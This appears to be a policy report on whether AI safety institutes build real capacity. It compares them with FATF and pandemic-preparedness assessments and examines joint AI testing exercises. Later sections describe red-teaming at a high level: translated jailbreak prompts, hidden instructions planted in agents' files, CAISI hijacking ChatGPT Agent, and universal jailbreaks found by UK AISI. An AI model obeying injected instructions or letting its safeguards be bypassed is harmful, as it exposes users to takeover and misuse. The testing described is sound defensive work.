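Some of the gap comes from how FATF keeps its records. A country that passes a better law after its assessment can have its rating for that rule raised, but its effectiveness ratings stay the same until the next full assessment, which may be many years later. Just over half of countries satisfied FATF's rule on assessing risk when assessors first reported, and 75 per cent did after later upgrades. On the related outcome, 34 per cent had satisfactory results. The gap in the published figures is therefore about 41 points, but it was only about 17 points when assessors looked at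 both at the same time.

The rise from 36 to 76 per cent is also hard to interpret, because FATF revised its rules in 2012 and its comparisons of individual rules over time use 176 countries from the earlier round but 120 from the later one. The Basel Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison by following the same 113 countries and territories from their first report in the later round to their latest update. Their average compliance rose by 12 percentage points, and more than half improved by less than 10 points.

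FATF credits its own assessments for the better rules. Nearly every country takes part, so there is no comparison group, but the claim is plausible. FATF publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses, which can make banks and investors wary of them. Most of the countries whose rules improved fastest had been on its "grey list". Mauritius gained 52 points and Botswana 50. By 2022 FATF had publicly identified more than 80 countries and territories, and over 60 had made enough changes to leave the process.

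Governments also seem to have been preparing for the assessors. FATF examined 59 of the reports closely and found that nearly two-thirds of countries had finished a national risk assessment in the year before the visit. For more than half, it was their first. FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach to passing laws, but it also offers a kinder explanation, that governments had not yet had time to act on what they had learned. Either explanation could be true of a particular country, and a single visit may not be enough to tell which.

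### Whether results caught up later

If rules come first and results follow, effectiveness should improve as the rules get older. Basel Institute on Governance reports the opposite, that average effectiveness fell from 30 per cent in 2021 to 28 per cent in 2024. (These figures are higher than FATF's 21 per cent, probably because the institute gives partial credit for moderate ratings.)

The average fell because assessors had reached countries with weaker systems, so the fall does not show that any country got worse. The average covered 115 countries and territories in 2021 and 178 in 2024, and follow-up reports did not rate effectiveness again. If the first 115 kept their average of 30 per cent, the 63 added later must have averaged about (178 × 28 − 115 × 30) / 63 ≈ 24 per cent.

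A new round of full assessments has now begun. By 26 May 2026, FATF (2026) had ratings for seven countries:

| Country | Satisfactory ratings for rules (of 40) | Satisfactory ratings for results (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
| Austria | 39 | 3 |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 |

Altogether, 93 per cent of the ratings for rules were satisfactory, compared with 56 per cent of the ratings for results. It would be a mistake to call the second figure progress from 21 per cent, because seven countries are too few, they are richer than most, and FATF has revised two of the outcomes.

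Comparing Austria with Latvia is more informative, because each has satisfactory ratings on 39 of the 40 rules, yet Latvia has satisfactory results on ten outcomes and Austria on only three. An index of laws would score them equally. Malaysia has satisfactory ratings on every rule but has trouble turning laundering investigations into prosecutions and convictions, according to APG, the regional body that assessed it jointly with FATF. Austria and Belgium were among FATF's founding members in 1989, so lack of time is a poor explanation for their results.

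None of the seven has weak rules, so we cannot tell from them whether a country could get good results without good rules. In the larger group of 120, effectiveness lagged behind compliance in nearly all areas. The money-laundering record suggests that countries usually adopt good rules before they get good results, and often adopt the rules without getting the results.

FATF has responded with new follow-up procedures. It gives each country a short list of priority actions and expects the country to have largely completed them within three years. This should make it harder for a government to satisfy FATF just by passing another law.

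### What the better-rated countries did differently

Nearly every country now has a financial intelligence unit, but only 28 per cent had satisfactory results in using financial intelligence. *Enhancing the effectiveness of the AML/CFT mechanism through a horizontal analysis* (2025), by the Egmont Group, the international association of these units, examines reports on 23 European and neighbouring jurisdictions to explain why. Police in the better-rated jurisdictions regularly used the units' findings to open investigations and trace money, while in the others the findings often went unused.

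This closely resembles the problem of a safety institute whose evaluations no minister reads. But the evidence is partly circular, because the assessors who gave the ratings also wrote the reasons that Egmont Group analysed. If assessors believe that police use is important, they will mention it when they give a good rating. The review is therefore more reliable evidence of what assessors value than of what catches launderers.

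FATF's evidence on company ownership has a different weakness, which is that it rests on few successes. Criminals often hide money behind companies whose real owners are secret, so authorities need a way to find the owners. In the sample of 59 reports, every country with satisfactory results used several sources of information instead of relying on one. But 84 per cent of the countries that used several sources still had unsatisfactory results, which leaves only about six successes. If the number of sources made no difference, all six would still have used several by chance a little under 10 per cent of the time. The evidence that a government must use several sources is therefore fairly weak, though using them would still be wise.

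Good effectiveness ratings also don't establish that there is less money laundering. The Basel Institute on Governance notes critics' point that many countries rated highly for both rules and results are favourite places to hide dirty money. This may be because launderers like stable countries with large banks, but nobody has a reliable enough count of laundering to tell. Boguslavska (2025), in *Basel AML Index 2025*, ranks 177 countries and territories by their risk of money laundering and related crimes, but states that the index is not meant to measure how much laundering takes place.

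FATF can therefore judge whether police and courts are doing their jobs, but it has little evidence about whether this reduces financial crime. This gap matters because financial institutions alone spent an estimated $206 billion on complying with the rules in 2023.

### Whether preparedness scores predicted COVID-19 deaths

Health researchers do have a count of harm, though it proved hard to use. The Global Health Security Index uses mostly public information to score 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to an outbreak. Its first edition came out in 2019, a few months before COVID-19 appeared, so the pandemic became an unplanned test of the index.

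In the first results, countries with higher scores tended to report more infections and deaths. The United States had the highest score of all and one of the worst records among rich countries. Critics could reasonably ask whether the index measured anything useful.

However, a well-prepared country also counts its deaths more accurately. Some countries with weak testing and record-keeping recorded only a small fraction of their COVID-19 deaths, so they looked safer than they were. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using excess deaths, the number of deaths above what would normally be expected. Many countries with high scores also have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people.

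Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, adjusted for both problems in 183 countries. They took each country's estimated excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 and divided them by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate:

ratio = excess deaths / Σ (American death rate at each age × number of people of that age)

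A ratio above 1 means that a country did worse than the United States for its age structure. In an invented example, two countries each have a million people and 1,950 excess deaths, but 20 per cent of people are old in the first and 5 per cent in the second. If the reference death rate is 1 per cent for old people and 0.05 per cent for everyone else, expected deaths are 2,400 in the first country and 975 in the second. Their ratios are about 0.8 and 2, so the younger country did much worse for its age structure even though the crude death rates are the same.

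Before this adjustment, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was +0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. After it, the correlation was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure. With a further adjustment for income, the ratio was 0.21 lower for each extra 5 points on the index, compared with a world average of 1.79. The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, which its makers published during the pandemic. The 2019 edition gave nearly identical results, so on these estimates of deaths, the 2019 scores had some predictive value.

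The result depends on whose estimates of deaths researchers use. Many countries have no complete record of deaths, so modellers have to estimate the missing ones. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. When they switched to estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link with the overall index disappeared. They point out that those estimates rely more on reported deaths, which could hide failures in badly prepared countries. That is a fair reason to prefer the institute's figures. But any model has to estimate missing deaths from other facts about a country, and if those include the quality of its health system, the link that researchers are looking for may be partly built into the estimates.

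Some of the researchers also work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that helps produce the index. When it announced the study, NTI concluded that investments made before the pandemic "saved lives". This may be true, but the study only found that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths. It did not compare similar countries that had and had not invested.

### Plans, exercises and governments that work

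The index's separate parts are more useful for judging form and function, because some concern particular preparations and others concern the country in general. Ledesma and colleagues correlated each with the age-adjusted ratio, where a more negative number means a stronger link with fewer deaths:

| What the index scored | Correlation with excess deaths, adjusted for age |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
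| Capacity in clinics and hospitals | −0.41 |
| Having a national emergency plan | −0.23 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |

Government effectiveness, meaning how well a government makes and carries out policy overall, accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in deaths between countries (0.60² = 0.36). Having an emergency plan accounts for about 5 per cent, and its link with deaths was no longer clear after the adjustment for income. The broad category that includes government effectiveness was the only one whose link with deaths held across all three sets of death estimates. The GHS Index reports that its own team also pointed to social, political and governance factors in an earlier study of excess deaths.

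This fits the view that a plan is worth little without a government able to carry it out, but the plans may also have done nothing. Ledesma and colleagues tested each indicator separately and adjusted only for income, so well-run countries that happened to have a plan would make plans look useful.

Countries that exercised their plans did not do clearly better, which counts against the view that practice matters more than paperwork. But the index is based mostly on public information, so it may measure useful practice poorly.

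The United States had plenty of laboratories and plans, but its officials did not use them well together, a problem that a total score can hide. Its ratio was only the 41st lowest among 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues attribute this partly to states adopting different policies, rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public.

PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, reports that higher scores strongly predicted fewer age-adjusted deaths in non-island countries but had no meaningful relationship with deaths in island countries. Islands can close their borders more easily, which may have helped them more than the capacities the index measures. A preparedness score is only useful if it covers the factors that turn out to matter, and its makers have to guess those beforehand.

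### What happened after training and advice

Country scores can show whether capable countries do better, but not whether outside help made them capable, which is what funders want to know. *Using Training to Build Capacity for Development* (2008), by the World Bank's internal evaluators, found that most of the training the Bank financed had taught participants something, but had improved what their organisations could do only about half the time.

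The evaluators relied mainly on participant surveys and case studies, which are a reasonable way to find out whether people used their training. These methods are less good at showing what would have happened without the training, so it may have made the difference less than half the time.

Some courses failed because they did not address what was holding the organisation back, and others because participants went home to jobs where they had no money, equipment or permission to use what they had learned. Better teaching would not have fixed these problems. A funder could prevent some of them by asking, before the course starts, what each official will do differently afterwards and whether their manager has agreed to it.

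The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reached a more favourable conclusion in *The IMF and Capacity Development* (2022). It judged that the IMF's training for officials and its advice to finance ministries, central banks and statistics offices were broadly effective, but it was less satisfied with how the IMF monitored the results. Cause is also particularly hard to establish here, because a government may be borrowing from the IMF while it receives advice. If it then improves its tax system, the advice may have helped, or the government may have made the change to get the loan.

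The OECD and the UN Development Programme launched Tax Inspectors Without Borders in 2015 to train local tax officials by sending experienced auditors to work beside them on real audits, often of multinational companies. The initiative credits this help with more than $2 billion in additional tax revenue.

Tax revenue is a much better measure than certificates, and tax authorities have good records of it. But it is hard to tell how much of the revenue is due to the expert, because the local team might have collected some of it alone. An evaluator could compare audits that had an expert with similar ones that did not, though officials probably request experts for the cases where they expect to recover the most.

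Even if none of the revenue would have been collected without the programme, it may not be evidence that the local officials have become better auditors, because the visitor might have done the difficult parts. Stronger evidence would be the same officials later winning a similar case without help. Unlike many programmes in the development cases, this one at least starts with the officials' actual work, so any failure to learn should be obvious the next time they face a large company alone.

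### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Safety institutes are much younger than any of these institutions. The oldest are three years old, while FATF was 24 when it announced separate ratings for results, so it would be unfair to expect safety institutes to match Latvia's ratings already. But the money-laundering record gives no reason to think that time alone will produce results. FATF could pressure governments with a public blacklist, which no AI body can do, and countries still often passed laws without getting results. A voluntary AI programme may well have the same problem.

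The pandemic studies give reason to be cautious about readiness indices in particular. If general government effectiveness predicts outcomes better than specific plans do, an AI readiness index may mostly identify countries that are well governed anyway. A funder who saw those countries handle AI well could easily credit their AI strategies. To find out whether the strategies help, researchers would have to compare countries with similarly effective governments but different strategies, and there may be few such pairs.

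They would also need a measure of harm from AI, and there is no agreed one. Counting reported incidents would make countries that detect more of them look worse, as happened to prepared countries during the pandemic. Suppose one country has 200 serious AI incidents and detects 10 per cent of them, while another has 100 and detects 60 per cent. The records would show 20 incidents in the first country and 60 in the second, so the second would appear to have three times as many when it actually had half as many. A programme that taught officials to spot incidents would likewise appear to increase them. Health researchers could use excess deaths instead, but there is no equivalent for AI-assisted fraud or a cyberattack that nobody traced to a model.

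AI harm also crosses borders easily. A regulator in Nairobi may do excellent work and still be unable to change a model trained in California. Harm in Kenya would then depend largely on American decisions, so comparing countries' capacity with the harm they suffer could make useful work look worthless.

Money laundering is the closer parallel because it also crosses borders and is hard to measure. FATF's assessors therefore rated things they could observe, such as whether police used the intelligence they received. An assessor of AI governance could likewise ask whether a regulator acted on an evaluation. This would not show that anyone was safer, but it would reveal differences between countries such as Austria and Latvia that a list of laws cannot.

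The speed of change is a more serious obstacle. FATF plans to assess its members about every six years, and even in finance, rules can go out of date between assessments. Average compliance with its rule on wire transfers rose from 50 to 71 per cent, but the Basel Institute on Governance points out that new payment systems had emerged that the rule did not cover. A country could improve its rating while more money moved through those systems. AI models change far more in six years than payment systems do. An institute that tested models well in 2026 might be using useless methods by 2028 and would still keep its good rating until 2032.

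## Whether joint testing lets countries evaluate AI on their own

An institute can keep up with changing models by testing them alongside more experienced institutes. The Network has published reports on three such exercises. As with the visiting tax auditors, a joint evaluation that goes well is weak evidence that every member could do the next one alone.

### The three exercises

| Exercise | Led by | What the members tested | Languages |
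|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Singapore, UK, US | One model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three existing sets of questions | 14 on one of the three sets |
| Second, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Whether two models gave harmful answers, and separately how well models could hack | 10 for harmful answers |
| Third, July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Whether AI agents would leak private data or help with fraud, and separately how well they could hack | 9 for leaks and fraud |

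According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the model in the pilot did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The pilot's report names only the three leads, though other members gave some input.

For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some asked for help with harms such as violent crime or copyright breaches, and others tried to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore put the prompts to two models, a third model judged the answers, and speakers of each language checked the judgements. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human reviewers accepted 85 per cent of one model's answers on average and 74 per cent of the other's. Answers were usually a little less safe in other languages than in English. The judging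 model disagreed with the human reviewers on 19 per cent of Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones, most often because an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful help.

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools. An agent could pass by, for example, refusing to create a fake identity or ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of only 46 and 23 per cent. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool wrongly, so these figures partly measure competence as well as safety. The members said they mainly wanted to learn how to test agents.

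In the hacking part, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two models on 119 puzzles and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. More randomness in the output made one model worse, but the published accounts differ on which. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, while UK AISI's summary of the same work, *International joint testing exercise*, lists Model F. The report by Seah and colleagues is longer and gives the underlying figures, so it is probably right. Only members able to rerun the test could check this without asking others.

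### What Kenya, Canada and the US did

Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, its staff reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In the third, they also wrote ten new fraud tasks and the simulated tools for them, and helped analyse the hacking attempts. These tasks were probably more original than France's, which came from an existing public test. Kenya's ten tasks made up about 6 per cent of the tasks on leaks and fraud. Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them by its own rules, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise.

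There is no record of Canada running one either. Canadian staff handled translation and review for Cantonese and Farsi, wrote the analysis for both languages, and later worked on the hacking transcripts. This work required judgement. For example, one prompt was meant to test whether a model would help somebody infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested this there. An evaluator who knew only the scoring guide could have marked a lawful answer as unsafe.

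The US became less involved over the three exercises, while Kenya became more involved. The US was one of the leads in the pilot, gave only some input to the hacking analysis in the second exercise, and took no part in the third. The exercise reports don't explain why. Although it withdrew from joint testing, the US remains a member of the Network and hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego, and the hacking tests in the third exercise used code that the US institute had written.

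### How Adan and colleagues studied control

Adan and colleagues wanted to know whether institutes and researchers who take part in evaluations could also conduct them on their own terms. They looked at four things:

- Power, or who is in charge of the evaluation
- Access, or the terms on which the evaluator can use computers and models, and for how long
- Adequacy, or whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and fits the place it is supposed to inform
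- Independence, or whether the evaluator can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue without somebody else's approval

Power over AI testing can be divided into authority over design, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, and authority over infrastructure, which means controlling the computing power, data, money and access to models. An evaluator can easily have one without the other. A university team might design an excellent test of a company's model but have to stop testing when the company ends its free access.

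A country can also have authority over only part of a test's design. Kenya chose the content of its ten fraud tasks, but Singapore had set the rules for judging whether an agent passed them.

The researchers applied these ideas to 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa, selected from more than 200 sources dated between late 2022 and the end of 2025. Three of the researchers coded every project separately and then settled their disagreements. They also recorded what each of the Network's ten members did in each of the three joint exercises, which makes 29 records because the US missed the third exercise.

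### What they found in Africa

| Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others, or shared | Others | 4 | None in one, minimal in one, not assessed in two |
| African team | Others | 3 | Partial |
| African team | Nobody, because the project ran no models | 2 | Covers written analysis only |
| African team | Partly the African team | 1 | Partial |
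| African team | African team | 2 | High |

The first row includes Kenya's work in the second and third joint exercises. It also includes a study in which hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans and researchers in Spain did all the analysis. The analysis needed only one ordinary graphics card, so a shortage of computing power cannot explain why it was all done in Spain.

Neither of the two highly independent projects needed much money. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied how much recorded speech a computer needs to learn to transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, and a foundation paid for the project's roughly 20 hours of processor time. A team from South African universities, with no dedicated funding, collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages and tested how well models could recognise the feelings in them.

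These projects are encouraging, but they are a long way from testing whether a company's newest model is dangerous. Both teams worked with models they could train or adapt themselves. None of the African benchmarking projects had documented access to a company's model before release, and more computing power would not have given them such access.

In the table, only teams with authority over both design and infrastructure were highly independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this follows partly from their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They say the cases also show that authority over design alone never raised independence above "partial". But they define partial independence as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that somebody else can withdraw, so a team with authority over design alone could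 hardly have scored higher. The table shows which arrangements exist, but it is not evidence that infrastructure produces independence.

Some of the coding is also debatable. Adan and colleagues say they treat a foundation's grant as the team's own resource and a company's free computing credits as only partly the team's own. They apply this rule to Lelapa AI, a South African company that used Microsoft credits. But they count AfroBench and IrokoBench, two other projects that relied heavily on company credits, as having no authority over infrastructure. Recoding these two would change their category, but their independence would still be partial.

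### What they found in the Network

In all eight cases where an institute led an exercise or part of one, it also ran models. Institutes ran models in five of the 14 other recorded roles. The remaining seven records are blank because the pilot's report does not describe what the other members did.

Canada matters here because national poverty cannot explain its position. Adan and colleagues conclude that how members divide the work also determines who runs models. This is plausible, but they relied only on documents, which cannot show whether Canada chose its role. It may have had plenty of computing power and decided that its translators were more useful. Kenya may also have preferred to specialise. Some roles may have gone unrecorded, since the leads wrote most of the reports and probably described their own work more fully. The researchers plan to interview participants, which should help.

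Their records also show an encouraging increase in participation, which they don't emphasise. Only one of the seven members that were not leads ran models in the second exercise, but four of seven did in the third. Of those four, Australia had run models before, but France, Korea and the EU AI Office had not. France tried a different model and a different way of instructing the judge, and Korea tested six more models of various sizes. Japan, however, moved from running its own tests to reviewing and translating.

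This is some evidence that joint testing spreads the practice of running models, but it is not strong. These institutes may have been able to run models all along, and the third exercise may have just offered them more to do. Still, it counts against the idea that members stay in the role they start with.

### The case for dividing the work

Ten institutes gain little by all doing the same work. Singapore has a testing platform and Kenya has Kiswahili speakers, so it makes sense for Singapore to run the models and Kenya to check the answers. Using one platform also makes the results easier to compare. The members split the analysis of the hacking tests among themselves, also to avoid duplicating work.

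Richer countries also rely on others. Australia ran tests in both of the later exercises, but in the second it drew on researchers from its national science agency, a university and three other organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). It seems unfair to count it against Kenya that it borrows some expertise from abroad when Australia borrows expertise at home.

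Kenya's work was also essential to the results. In the third exercise, the two judging models disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the language, with generally the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Without Kiswahili speakers, the members would not have known how far to trust the automatic scores. The same four Kenyan staff are credited on both reports, so they could use what they learned from the first in the next, but Kenya could lose much of its experience if they left.

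Dividing the work is efficient only while the partners keep doing their share. In the pilot, the US ran the question set that covered 14 languages, and eight months later it was no longer taking part. If Singapore's government lost interest too, the other members would need somebody else who could run the tests.

Kenya could probably repeat some of the work without asking for permission. Adan and colleagues found no document giving Kenya the right to rerun the second exercise, but Singapore published the translated prompts and its testing software, and anyone can download the two models. The smaller one, Gemma 2, has 27 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They take up 54 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each and fit on one high-end graphics processor. Staff time may therefore be a bigger obstacle than permission or equipment. The third exercise is harder to repeat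 because the published reports do not name the models.

### Whether institutes adopted the shared methods

Even members that cannot repeat a test alone can benefit from agreeing how to do one well. On 13 February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists. Under these, evaluators should decide beforehand what an evaluation is for and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should match the test to its purpose, since measuring a model's best performance requires different settings from measuring its everyday performance. They should also check the quality of their results, state how uncertain those results are, describe each evaluation separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, and consider different languages and cultures.

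These points are sensible but general, so an institute could endorse them all without changing anything. The Network's July guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), is much more specific. For example, it tells evaluators to keep the questions used to adjust a test separate from those used for the final score. Otherwise, an evaluator who keeps rewording the instructions until the score rises may end up with wording that suits only those questions, and so overestimate the model. An outsider could easily check whether an institute's next report describes such a split.

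The guidance does not cover building new tests, interpreting results or testing agents. It would therefore have been of limited help with Kenya's most original contribution, which was to build new tests for agents. The step-by-step advice also omits testing in different languages, although this was one of the eight points and all three exercises involved it. The guidance should help a new institute run standard tests, but that was already the easiest part of the job to copy. UK AISI says the members will work on agents next.

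So far, the evidence that institutes have adopted these methods is mostly more documents. Australia has put the guidance on a government website. Canada's institute cites it in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which advises evaluators to give enough detail for others to repeat their work where possible, and to report a margin of error. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, its score on similar questions could plausibly be between 74 and 89 per cent, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better. This is good advice, but it does not show that the institute's own tests have changed.

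The third exercise provides a baseline for judging whether they do. In the part on leaks and fraud, the members ran each test once and kept the models' names secret. If their next report gives results from several runs and names the models, their practice would have changed, though it might have changed without the consensus.

The US played a large part in writing the shared methods even though it left the joint tests. NIST, the American standards agency, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the consensus reflects many of its institute's own efforts, including a draft guide to automated testing. NAAIMES then built its guidance on that draft. Adan and colleagues worry about frameworks that evaluators in poorer countries had no part in writing. This hardly matters for statistical rules, because a margin of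 error works the same way everywhere, but it matters more for rules that define what counts as harm.

### Harms that the tests may miss

A broader criticism of safety institutes is that they focus on what the newest models might do, such as help build a weapon, and neglect harm from AI that people in poorer countries already use. The joint exercises partly address this criticism because they covered the everyday problems of fraud and private data leaks, in languages that companies often neglect. Tests for dangerous abilities also matter to poorer countries, because cyberattacks can easily cross borders.

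Adan and colleagues studied three safety-testing projects and found that only Kenya's ten tasks dealt with risks defined in Africa. They also report that Kenyan researchers criticized HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, for neglecting tropical diseases. A model could score well on such a test and still give a clinic in Kisumu bad advice about malaria.

Harm also depends on how people use a model. A bank might connect a fairly safe model to poor data and so turn down good borrowers, and no test of the model alone would reveal this. In February the Network's members listed how to test whole systems as an open question, and Singapore's institute has since published some advice on it. For now, a funder who mainly wants to prevent this sort of harm might do better to support a health or banking regulator than to pay for a seat in a joint exercise.

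### What would show that ability had grown

Adan and colleagues propose conditions for future exercises. Each member would lead the work on at least one type of harm, including the scoring, and would get its own access to models and computing power under written terms lasting several years. Members could also publish separately and keep using the tests they helped build. Kenya's position in the third exercise partly met some of these conditions, but Kenya had no documented direct access to models.

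These are good conditions, but meeting them would mostly show that a member had the opportunity to become independent. A record of the member using that opportunity would be stronger evidence. For example, Kenya's institute could run the Kiswahili tasks on a newer model without Singapore's help, find where the judging model goes wrong, correct the scoring and publish the results. If it did this again two years later with different staff, that would clearly show that the institute had the ability, and not just four people in it.

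Such a record would also help show whether a country specialises by choice or because it can't do the other work. If Canada ran one full evaluation and then went back to translating, everyone would know that it had chosen to specialise. Members could also arrange blind tests of one another's skills.

Korea may be the closest to having such a record. It reviewed answers in the second exercise and ran its own variations in the third. It then worked with Singapore on a separate test of whether agents leak data during 12 ordinary office tasks. The two institutes described this test in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). The later paper, by Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), lists the Korean authors first. That may be because they did most of the work, or because Korea comes before Singapore in the alphabet. A statement of which institute ran the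 models would be better evidence.

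## What safety institutes have changed at AI companies and in governments

An institute that can run its own evaluations still has to get somebody to act on the results. The best places to look for evidence of this are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested leading companies' models since 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic credit them with specific changes. If these two had changed nothing, younger institutes with less access would be unlikely to have done better.

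### Weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed

The most precise claim is about ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to it in 2025, and CAISI's experts later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. Its experts then combined the flaws with a way of misleading the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. They told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

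The report very likely caused the fix, since OpenAI is unlikely to have finished an unrelated repair of the same flaws on almost the same day. It is much harder to say how long the flaws would have lasted without CAISI, but finding them took expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI, which suggests that nobody else was about to report them.

The UK institute's work with OpenAI was longer and more varied. From May 2025 its staff attacked the safeguards meant to stop people using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. Each time they attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it and they attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week. The institute made more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI says some led to changes in its products, some to better enforcement of its rules, and some to further training of its classifiers, the programs that check for dangerous requests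 and answers. It does not say how many led to a fix.

Anthropic published a similar account on the same day. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers from both governments attacked several versions of the company's classifiers and found a range of weaknesses. Anthropic patched some of these individually, but after one particularly sophisticated attack it redesigned the structure of its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. The redesign probably took more work than any other change either company attributes to an institute. It is better evidence of influence than a quick patch, because a company would not redesign its safeguards merely as a courtesy.

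Some of the fixes may have protected the public less than they seem to. Both companies gave the testers help that no criminal would have, such as unreleased prototypes and details of how the safeguards worked. OpenAI also switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts. The company acknowledges that the UK institute therefore found some failures that would have been much harder for a real attacker to find.

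Four organisations have published statements about this work, but only the two companies give their own accounts of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short post that links to the companies' accounts and contains no findings of its own. NIST (2025), which houses CAISI, credited it with "concrete security improvements" and also referred readers to the companies. Treating all four statements as independent evidence would therefore count the same evidence twice.

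The two companies also have reasons to praise CAISI generously. Praise for voluntary testing may make compulsory testing look less necessary. OpenAI has since argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, with CAISI at the centre of a single national regime, so it benefits if people think CAISI is good at its job. On the other hand, admitting to flaws in a product that people already use is slightly embarrassing, and CAISI could have contradicted the details. The claim also fits what NIST announced in 2024, when the US institute signed its first agreements with the two companies and planned to give them feedback on possible safety improvements.

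### Bypasses in every round of testing

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model, describing the model's risks and the tests run on it. The table of contents for the GPT-5.5 card lists hacking evaluations by both CAISI and the UK institute. These entries are outputs because they show that tests took place, not that anyone changed the model.

The card for GPT-5.6, released in summer 2026, contains more evidence of change. Penligent, which writes about computer security, summarises the relevant part. The UK institute looked for universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safety rules for many different harmful requests. In every round of testing before the launch, it found some that got the model to help with hacking, in some cases within hours. OpenAI reproduced those attacks and took steps against them, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

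The institute's reports led to real fixes, but nobody involved thought the problem was solved, and OpenAI released the model anyway. This does not prove that the release was a mistake. OpenAI argues that an attacker must complete a chain of steps to do severe harm, and that its safeguards would stop the attacker at a later step. Still, counting only the jailbreaks that OpenAI fixed would give a much too optimistic picture.

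OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks itself. The UK institute still found jailbreaks that OpenAI had not yet blocked. This is some evidence that outside testers notice things a company misses, although OpenAI may have done part of its search after the institute's testing.

### Whether a test has ever delayed a release

There is no documented case of a company delaying or withdrawing a model because of a safety institute's test results, though three events in 2026 come close.

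The first involved two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide, Tom's Hardware reported. The concern came from industry rather than CAISI. Amazon and five other companies had found a way round Fable 5's limits on hacking, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

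CAISI's known role in this was therefore to help the models return. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought so in early June, the government either did not ask for its opinion or did not follow it. If CAISI reached that view only later, it could not have influenced the decision to impose the controls. Its review may well have made officials more willing to lift them, but the public record shows only that the review happened before the controls were lifted.

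Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had requested the limit, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The White House had already seen what the model could do, so an earlier CAISI test may have prompted the request, but Axios does not report one. CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July.

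Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a source who said the government had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied this and said decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive".

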